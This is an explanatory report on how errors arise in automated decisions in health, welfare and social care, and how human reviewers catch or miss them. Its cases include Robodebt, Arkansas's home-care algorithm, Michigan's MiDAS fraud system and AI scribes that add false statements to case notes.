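# Human oversight of automated decisions in health and social care: how errors arise, spread and are caught

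## Where automated decisions enter health and social care

Health services, social-work agencies and benefit offices make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as whether to renew a prescription, how much home care an older person gets, whether a report about a child leads to a visit, and whether an application for unemployment benefit succeeds. Software now does part of this work, and in some programmes all of it. Some of this software follows fixed rules that officials wrote, some uses machine learning, which derives its scoring from past cases, and some uses language models, which generate text. Human oversight means that a person checks what the software produces and can correct it.

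In this report, the practitioner is the clinician, social worker or trained assessor who would otherwise make or correct the decision, and the client is the patient, benefit claimant, child or family whom the decision affects. The output is what the system produces, which may be a score, a classification, a recommendation, a note or a decision. An override occurs when a practitioner replaces the output with a different decision.

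### Five steps of a case

A hypothetical 82-year-old woman who lives alone comes home from hospital after a fall and asks her local council for help with washing and meals. A social worker records what she says, and someone turns the record into an assessment or a score. Someone then decides what help she gets, and someone reviews that decision. Other practitioners later use her file to make further decisions. Software can take part in each of these steps.

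At the record step, a tool transcribes the visit and a language model drafts the case note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counted 85 local authorities that use such tools in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 98% of GPs have access to one through a single platform, though this figure doesn't show how many use it. The data on children's services are better. In the Local Government Association's survey *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), which 110 of 151 English authorities answered, 79% reported using AI, and 53% of those had bought Magic Notes, a note-writing product for social work. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that 28% of nearly 1,700 American physicians use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

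A drafted note can include the tool's inferences as well as what was said. For example, the woman may say "I manage the stairs" and the draft may read "client is independently mobile". *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports a concern among English councils and suppliers that the boundary between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded is often unclear. The briefing, written for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, draws on six interviews and one meeting of 54 people, so it shows what concerns people in the field but not how often the problem occurs.

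The assessment comes next. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, describes a rules-based algorithm that sorts older people into funding levels. Child-welfare agencies use models that score the risk to a child. Sensors in the woman's home might add evidence, for instance that she gets up four times a night. Lacey's contributors pointed out that such data can support more care as well as less.

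At the decision step, the software may also issue the result. If the woman lived in Utah and needed her blood-pressure tablets renewed, an AI agent from Doctronic could handle the request. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's pilot, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

Reviews can take place before a decision takes effect or months afterwards, and software often picks the cases. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should re-examine. American states are buying AI to scan food-benefit applications for mistakes before paying out. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls these systems untested.

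O'Reilly reports that 28% of physicians use AI to generate chart summaries and 30% use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. About half of the English authorities in the Local Government Association's survey let approved local partners view care records. The next doctor to see a patient may therefore read an AI summary of a note that AI drafted, and may never speak to the social worker who saw the patient in person.

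### How far the practitioner is removed

With the same program, a practitioner may be in charge of a decision or have no part in it, depending on how much authority the agency gives her. Most arrangements fit one of four degrees of authority.

In the mildest form of automation, the system only advises: the practitioner sees a score beside the rest of the file and makes her own decision. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they used such scores. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

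At the next level of automation, the system sets a default that stands unless the practitioner overrides it. An automatically drafted case note works this way in practice, because it becomes the record if the social worker signs it unedited. The practitioner keeps full authority, but accepting the default takes less effort than changing it.

Some systems go further and lock the output, so the practitioner who handles the case has no authority to change it. Australia's home-care assessments are a current example. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, in Orange City Life, reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants the law changed so that assessors can override the algorithm.

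In fully automated decisions, no practitioner takes part, and a client who thinks the result is wrong can only appeal. Nav, Norway's welfare agency, processes some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit, retirement pension and several other benefits this way, and the system decides both whether to grant the application and to what extent. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, also makes decisions "without human input", but only where the law and the known facts leave nothing to weigh up, and it rules out using machine learning and statistical models to make them. Kela's restriction means that applying the rule takes no judgement, but a decision can still be wrong if the rule or the facts on file are wrong.

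An agency can move along this scale over time. Utah's pilot programme aims to have an AI agent renew prescriptions autonomously, but physicians review its output for the first 250 patients as an initial safeguard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in this first phase when five months of results came out in May 2026.

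Official descriptions of where a system sits on the scale can understate its effect on people. The DWP says that its staff will always make the decisions on claims selected for review, which puts its model in the mildest degree. But a review is a burden on the claimant, and the model helps determine who has to go through one. The phrase "human in the loop" is even less informative, because it is used for any arrangement that keeps a person involved. Lacey's contributors nearly all supported having a human in the loop, but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy office.

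### Names for the errors

Systems that flag cases make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a case that has no problem, as when a fraud model flags a claim and the payments turn out to be correct. A false negative is a missing flag, as when a prescribing system shows no warning for two drugs that are dangerous together.

A false negative harms the client when the flag would have brought extra care, and a false positive harms her when the flag brings an investigation. These false positives can be numerous. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that IBTimes UK cites, found that only 21% of Universal Credit reviews identify a payment error, so roughly four in five find none. That figure describes the reviews in general, not the performance of the model now on trial. False positives can also affect some groups more than others. Computer Weekly reported that Sweden's social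 insurance agency suspended a fraud-detection model that had wrongly and disproportionately flagged women, low earners and people with foreign backgrounds.

Practitioners who use automated systems make errors of their own. In an error of commission, a practitioner follows a wrong output, as when a doctor renews a drug because the system recommends it, even though the chart records a bad reaction to it. In an error of omission, a practitioner misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pharmacist hands over two drugs that are dangerous together because no warning appeared. Both errors often result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence. For example, a social worker might accept a rating of "low need" without opening the hospital letter that contradicts it.

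### The arithmetic of review

Putting a person after the system sounds as though it must help. Whether it does depends on three quantities. Let e be the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Let f be the wrongful change rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. The residual error rate, the share of decisions still wrong after review, is then

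residual error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors that she introduces.

Suppose the system gets 5% of cases wrong (e), and the reviewer corrects 40% of those errors (c) but changes 2% of the correct outputs to wrong ones (f). In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors. The reviewer catches 20 of these and misses 30, and she introduces 19 new errors among the 950 correct outputs. After the agency has paid for 1,000 reviews, 49 decisions are wrong, one fewer than without review. The residual error rate is 4.9%, compared with 5% without review.

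A 2% wrongful change rate sounds small, but it applies to 950 cases, while the 40% catch rate applies to only 50. Review reduces errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f. With e at 5% and c at 40%, the break-even value of f is about 2.1%, so the reviewer in the example is barely on the right side of it. The residual error rate for other values, with e held at 5%, looks like this:

| Catch rate (c) | f = 0% | f = 2% | f = 4% |
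|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Three of the nine combinations are worse than no review. In the bottom right-hand corner, a reviewer who learns to distrust the system may catch twice as many of its errors but also make twice as many wrongful changes, and she ends at 4.8%, about where she began. A general readiness to intervene is no substitute for being able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

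The effect of review also depends on how accurate the system is. With c still at 40% and f at 2%, review lowers the error rate from 20% to 13.6%. But if the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the same review raises the error rate to about 2.6%, because there are very few errors to catch and many correct decisions that reviewers can wrongly change.

All this assumes that the reviewer properly corrects every error she notices. In practice, she may notice that a care package is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. If she does this for one in ten of the errors she notices, the result in the worked example becomes 5.1%, and the review does net harm. The formula also counts all errors equally, so an agency that cares more about a missed danger than an unnecessary visit would have to weight the two differently.

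Agencies seldom publish c or f. They are more likely to publish how often reviewers agree with the system, which is a different measure. Doctronic's agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, in a small sample. The other 9% could be mistakes by the agent that the physicians caught, sound recommendations that they overruled, or a mixture. Some of the recommendations they agreed with could also have been wrong. To tell these cases apart, an agency needs to know the right answer independently of both the system and the reviewer.

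### Why agencies automate, and the fair comparison

Money and staff time come up in nearly every account. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers about transcription tools and found that financial pressure, staff shortages and paperwork were driving adoption, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the same institute, thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that somebody reviews the output properly. Eurofound, an EU agency, accepts that digital benefit systems more broadly can lower administrative costs but finds no good evidence that the savings pay for extra support. American states have a more direct incentive, since the federal government now penalises those that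 make too many food-benefit payment errors.

Waiting lists are the second reason. ANAO counted about 113,150 Australians waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Utah wants to keep prescription renewals moving where doctors are scarce, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists lighter workloads, steadier refills and wider access as the expected gains. But automation shortens a queue only if it speeds up the step people are waiting for, so an algorithm that assigns a funding level after the assessor's visit does little for someone still waiting for that visit.

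The third reason is that practitioners disagree with each other. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) note in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* that welfare agencies explore automated decision support partly to improve consistency. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* tested a triage scale for use before patients reach hospital. Raters placed each of 30 written cases in one of four urgency levels. Nine cases ended up in all four levels, depending on the rater, and all raters agreed on only three. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.602 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance), which the researchers call poor.

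Raters in that study could also move a patient up on their own judgement. When the researchers excluded those moves, alpha rose only to 0.621, so most of the disagreement arose while people were applying a standard tool. Gibbs et al. (2025), in *Which factors in a child welfare worker's environment influence their decision-making*, likewise describe child-welfare decisions that vary even with standardised assessment tools. These findings should temper hopes for automation. Software will apply a formula identically every time, but if two assessors enter different answers for the same woman, she still gets two different results. Applying a formula consistently also does not make it accurate, since a wrong formula will produce wrong answers consistently.

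Practitioners also make errors when they work without an automated system, so the fair comparison is with their measured error rate on the same cases, not with a standard of no errors. In the worked example, the system with review gets 4.9% of decisions wrong. If practitioners alone would get 10% wrong, the agency has about halved its errors, even though the review contributed almost nothing. If they would get 3% wrong, clients are worse off, even with a reviewer. The comparison is feasible for drug interactions, where an expert panel can usually establish the right answer. It is much harder for hours of home care, because practitioners may disagree about what the woman needs, and a study of agreement like the triage one cannot show which of them is right. Even Doctronic's 91% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how often two physicians agree on the same renewal request.

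## Errors from wrong rules, missing data and poor proxies

Software can work as designed and still decide a case wrongly. The rule may be wrong, facts about the client may be missing or miscoded, or the system may predict something that only roughly tracks what the agency cares about. The program runs normally in all three situations, so a practitioner can catch the error only if she has evidence the system lacks and the authority to act on it. Several of the best-documented cases come from benefit offices and home-care programmes, and some involved calculations simple enough to do by hand.

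### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a client earns in each fortnight, and clients report those earnings as they go. The tax office holds the total that an employer paid over a period, which could be as long as the financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the two figures. If they differed and the client did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the client's income in each one.

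Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, the first A$150 a fortnight is free and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The calculation then runs:

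(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 overpaid per fortnight

A$425 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$5,525

She owes nothing, because she had no income in those 13 fortnights. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,077.50.

Every input in this example is true, but the system lacks the dates when the income was earned. If the employer's record had shown that the A$26,000 covered only the first 13 fortnights, averaging over those fortnights would have given A$2,000 in each and no debt. Employers did not have to give such exact dates, and exact dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from week to week. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

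DHS had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only been a reason to look at a file. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's description of the older process. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, asked the client about the discrepancy and, if there was no ready explanation, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Officers sometimes averaged a client's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the client had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

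Robodebt kept the data match but dropped the investigation. The tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the client disproved it. That sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. By late 2016 it was sending out 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

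The scheme therefore depended on clients to do the checking that officers used to do, and DHS had evidence that most would not. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of clients made contact. Some people had moved house since they were on benefit and never saw the letter. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, but were not warned that the system would then average it. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

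A Commonwealth Ombudsman investigation that year found that about 20% of people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had supplied more information, which was consistent with the earlier manual process, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*. The 20% includes only the errors that clients managed to disprove. A woman who never opened the letter, or whose old employer had gone out of business, was still recorded as a debtor. The similar rates therefore don't show that the new process was as accurate as the old one, because a process could reach 20% by making few errors that clients mostly corrected or many that they mostly didn't.

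The Commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the Commission concluded that the scheme gave wrong results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for working out a person's income. Government lawyers had raised that legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and DHS kept averaging income for years after tribunals began to reject the practice.

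The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in 2020 and cancelled the unpaid debts, and a first class-action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric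 illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, oversimplified the Commission's message on automation when he summed it up as saying that there should have been a human in the loop. DHS staff ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, and they too relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when a client did not respond. An officer who applies the averaging rule by hand also gets A$5,525. The older process protected clients because officers collected evidence from them and their employers before anyone decided that there was a debt.

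### Miscoded and missing data in home care

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and needs help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe. When she joined a home-care programme in Arkansas in 2008, the nurse who assessed her gave her 56 hours of help a week, the most the programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor came for a routine reassessment, typed her answers to the usual questions into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours. Her condition had not improved. Dobbs told The Verge that neither she nor the assessor seemed to fully understand what was happening.

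Arkansas had introduced an algorithm from interRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers. The algorithm, which fits on about 20 printed pages, uses about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use, to place each client in a category with a set number of hours. Assessors previously had wide leeway to award the hours they thought necessary. State officials said that the old method was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that a substantial percentage of clients gained hours under the new one. Clients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism and no data on how many people had gained or lost hours. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that nearly half of the people on the programme had their hours cut.

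With categories like these, a single missing item, such as a diagnosis the system doesn't register, can drop a client into a lower category and take away many hours at once, even if every other answer on the form is correct.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer with Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of clients, and the lawsuit revealed faults of this kind. The state's software contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The contractor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, the condition Dobbs has, which led to incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. These errors cannot explain all of the cuts, because the state had expected the new categories to change some people's hours.

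In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The ruling therefore did not settle how many hours a person in Dobbs's position should get. Her assessor was well placed to see that she needed as much help as before and could have awarded it under the old arrangement, but under the new one the algorithm set the number of hours, as an algorithm does in Australia's home-care assessments.

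In Idaho the data problem arose earlier, when the state was designing its formula. Around 2011 the state changed how it set budgets for severely disabled people, and some of them lost as much as 42% of their funds. It refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012, and it came out in court that the state had started with deeply flawed data, discarded most of it and built the formula on the rest. Clients could appeal, but Richard Eppink, the branch's legal director, told The Verge that the people hearing the appeals did not understand the formula either, and that they said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

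In the mid-2000s, coders turning Colorado's policy into software put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One result was that some pregnant women could not get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An official who checked the written policy would have found nothing wrong, because the errors were in the software.

### One person, five formulas

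Even if Arkansas had fixed its code for diabetes and cerebral palsy, it would still have had to decide how much help to give for each level of disability, and American states decide this very differently. *Calculated Need*, a 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil for the research and advocacy group Upturn, compares the formulas used to decide who is eligible for Medicaid home care in Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. All five jurisdictions use the same interRAI questionnaire, which has more than 250 questions. They also apply the same federal requirement, that a client must need the level of care that an institution such as a nursing home would otherwise provide, but federal law leaves each state to define that level.

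The researchers ran one real person's anonymised answers through each formula. The person had heart failure, chronic lung disease and diabetes, had survived a stroke, was incontinent, and had severe pain and constant trouble with balance. Missouri had provided this person with home care for years, but stopped when it changed its formula.

| Jurisdiction | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Eligible | 87.5 points; 50 needed |
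| Nebraska | Eligible | Fits one of four qualifying profiles |
| Missouri | Ineligible | 9 points; 18 needed |
| Washington, DC | Ineligible | 7 points; 9 needed |
| New Jersey | Ineligible | Too little help needed with daily activities |

Much of the difference comes from how each formula counts help with everyday activities. The questionnaire rates most of these from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (fully dependent). The person in the example needed "limited assistance", rated 3, with personal hygiene and dressing the lower body. For bathing, walking, using the toilet and dressing the upper body, the person only needed someone to set things up, which is rated 1. Missouri gives no points for any activity except eating until the rating reaches 3, so the set-up help earned no points. Washington, DC gives the same single point for any rating from 1 to 3. New Jersey requires limited assistance with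 at least three activities unless the client also has cognitive problems, and this person needed it with two.

A formula can use more of the questions and still be less generous. This person didn't qualify under Missouri's formula, which uses 57 of them, but scored far above the threshold under Mississippi's, which uses 48 plus 23 of the state's own.

Osman and colleagues chose someone whom Missouri had just cut off, so their example shows that the five formulas can disagree about a client, but not how often they do. Some evidence on how many people a change of formula can affect comes from Washington, DC, which switched to its current formula in 2018. Of the 1,591 people it reassessed over the following months, 14% lost their home care because they did not meet the new standard.

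The researchers argue that these formulas are budgetary tools and do not measure need at all. Their best evidence is the minutes of meetings between Nebraska's Medicaid agency and its consultants. The consultants offered to adjust the formula so that fewer current clients would qualify, if the state wished, and one of them called the idea that eligibility is clear-cut "a myth". The researchers also claim that no formula of this kind can be good. That is harder to accept, because a programme with a limited budget has to set priorities somehow, and an assessor with full discretion also sets priorities, but nobody else can read them.

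The comparison makes it hard to state an error rate for such a system. Missouri's formula may have applied the state's definition perfectly, so the state would record no error, even though a client with the same answers would get help in Nebraska. A reviewer who checks only whether the software followed Missouri's rule would then approve the refusal.

The questionnaire can also miss needs that vary from day to day. For everyday activities, assessors record the most help that the client needed during the previous three days. Someone whose pain comes and goes may have had three good days and look independent. A second assessor who visited the same afternoon would probably give the same ratings, so somebody would have to ask about earlier days to find the error.

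### Health spending as a substitute for health need

A system with complete data and correct code can also go wrong by predicting the wrong thing. The standard example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores and the medical records of about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015.

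The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. No database records need directly, so the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Sick people tend to cost more, and insurers record every bill, but a patient generates costs only when she gets care. Someone who can't take time off work, lives far from a clinic or distrusts doctors may be very ill and still cost little. The researchers found that Black patients generated about US$1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

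The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so a test of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had equal access, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

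The hospital sent primary care doctors information about each patient who scored above the 55th percentile and asked whether the programme would help. The doctors' choices corrected a small part of the bias, much less than the researchers could correct by training a model to predict health instead of cost. This is a weak result for human review, although the doctors were not asked about patients below the threshold, however ill those patients were.

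The researchers took their findings to the developer, which reproduced them in a national dataset of about 3.7 million insured patients. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, and told it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The records in the study are now more than ten years old, so its numbers can't be used to judge the products that hospitals buy today. The method still applies to any system trained on a substitute measure. An agency can collect direct evidence of what it wants to know and check whether people with equal scores are alike in that respect.

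### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In Robodebt and in Arkansas, the agency changed its rule and reduced the practitioner's part in the decision at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Michigan comes closer to allowing a comparison. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases without staff, while staff had some involvement in others, and the agency later reviewed both groups.

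The penalty for fraud could be 400% of the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, according to a document from the Maryland General Assembly. A trivial discrepancy could lead to a finding of fraud. Northern Express (2025) described a client named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported her actual pay for each week, so the figures did not match, and MiDAS issued a finding of fraud without human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

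Michigan averaged wages in the same way as Robodebt, but also accused people of dishonesty based on the result. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly across its 13 weeks. If a man earned US$2,600 in the first four weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefit for the other nine, averaging would give him US$200 in every week. He would therefore appear to have hidden nine weeks of work.

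The state reviewed the fully automated cases first. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gave the counts behind that percentage. The figures for cases that involved staff come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published when the agency was about halfway through reviewing them.

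| | Fully automated | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Other figures measure different things. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, but people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The Maryland document mentions a review of 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone, 85% of them wrongly. That is nearly twice the state's own count, and the document doesn't explain the difference. Ford School (2024), a University of Michigan explainer, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and reports a settlement of US$20 million. The agency used 40,000 for everyone whose case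 was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed.

The table does not show that staff halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The agency's description, "some level of staff involvement", could cover anything from a full investigation to a single click. Staff may also have handled cases in which the client had answered the agency's questions or the evidence was stronger to begin with.

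A rough calculation suggests that the groups did differ. Suppose the flags that reached staff were wrong as often as the others, at 930 in every 1,000. Even if staff upheld all 70 correct flags, they would have had to dismiss all but about 63 of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 93%, for 47.5% of their findings to be wrong. Staff would then have upheld only 133 flags in every 1,000, so the 28,000 findings in this group would have required about 210,000 flags, which is impossible if MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in all. Either the cases that staff handled were stronger from the start, or the two reviews applied different standards.

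The standard matters for the second group. In 72% of that group's reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency now reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it said that employers were often hard to persuade. Some of these clients may have hidden earnings that nobody could prove any longer. If the agency had let all the averaging cases stand, its reversal rate would have been about 13%. The 47.5% is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who were innocent could be lower.

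Those cases are also the clearest evidence about the staff. In roughly 4,900 of them, a person had taken some part in the decision and the accusation still rested on averaged wages. Averaging was the agency's practice at the time, so an employee who followed it would have had no reason to object to the result. The state's reviews left out the flags that staff examined and dismissed, because those flags never became fraud findings. Without them, there is no way to work out how many of the system's errors the staff caught.

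## False statements in AI-written case notes

Formulas and risk scores use the facts in a client's file without checking them, and language models now write part of that file. A false sentence in a case note looks like the sentences around it, so removing it depends largely on the one practitioner who heard the conversation.

### From conversation to filed record

Producing a record with one of these tools takes five steps: recording, transcription, summary, the practitioner's edit and filing.

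The recording captures only sound, so if a social worker notices an empty fridge but doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will leave it out even if the software works perfectly. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) distinguishes content that a model dropped from content that was never in the recording. The recorder can also change the conversation. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute described children who disliked the device because of bad experiences of being recorded in police interviews.

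Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Bruff said that it can perform worse for people with speech impediments, some accents or a first language other than English. Many of its mistakes are easy to see, such as a garbled surname. The dangerous ones leave a sentence that still makes sense, as when "I can't manage the bath" becomes "I can manage the bath".

Next, a language model condenses the transcript into a note, often under the headings that the agency's own documents use, and it can add things that nobody said. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products, two of which wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls the clinician said that she would normally examine the patient but could not, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash. In another consultation, two products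 recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. Physicians quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reported invented diagnoses, symptoms and medication recommendations, and wrong immunisation records.

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Bruff gave the example of a note that dwelt on the weather or someone's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing the child. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the same webinar that he thinks of his council's tool, Magic Notes, as a Dictaphone and a typist. That is a fair description of transcription, but summarising also involves leaving things out, which isn't a typist's job. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* presents the opposite view, that such a tool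 works more like another clinician in the room, because it selects, filters and rewords what people say.

In Morgan's council, the worker must edit every note before copying it into the case system. A later reader may be unable to tell which sentences the worker wrote and which she left unchanged.

### Why fluent text is harder to check than a form

An omission is harder to notice in a prose summary than on a form, where a missing answer leaves a blank. If the model leaves out the client's penicillin allergy, the note still reads as complete.

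*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* argues that omissions burden the reviewer more than false statements do. She can see a false statement on the page and delete it, but to find an omission she has to realise that something is missing and reconstruct it from memory. This slightly overstates the difference, because the page doesn't show whether anyone actually said what is written there. She also has to rely on memory to recognise a false statement, although she at least has a sentence in front of her to check.

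The longer a social worker waits to check an AI-written draft, the less reliable her memory of the visit becomes. Suppose she sees four families on Tuesday and opens the drafts on Thursday. She probably remembers the gist of each visit better than the wording, so an invented sentence that fits the gist will not seem wrong to her. The draft is also more detailed than her recollection, and she may fill gaps in her memory with details from it. The recording would settle most doubts, but replaying an hour-long visit takes an hour, and she adopted the tool to save time.

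### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The fullest account of these tools in social work comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project, which published its findings in February 2026. The project held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law.

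One social worker found that her AI-written draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", though her client had never talked about it. "If I hadn't checked that", she said in a passage quoted in Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the entry could have had implications later on. CARE says false warnings of this kind have been reported in official records, but according to Bruff this worker deleted hers before it reached the council's system. Another interviewee had seen wrong names on a child's file, and an irrelevant passage about someone's cat, that got through after a colleague failed to proofread properly.

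Several people also complained about the drafts' tone, which they found too formal and not centred on the person. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. She could see that problem in a single note, but Parker points to a slight, persistent gender bias in summaries that is harder to spot. A worker who reads one woman's note has nothing to compare it with, so she may not notice if the tool plays down women's needs across hundreds of notes.

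The time people spent checking drafts varied widely. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the draft into the system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Both groups would count as a human in the loop. None of the interviewees reported errors getting into their own records, but some said they saw them in their colleagues' records. Workers know only about the errors they notice, so their confidence in their own notes is weak evidence that the notes are correct.

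The councils held social workers responsible for whatever they filed. The Institute warned that workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes that began in the software, and Bruff asked whether they should answer for decisions that technology companies made in Silicon Valley. Making the worker who heard the conversation check the note is reasonable, but less so if nobody tells her how thorough the check should be or gives her time to do it. The researchers found little guidance on either point.

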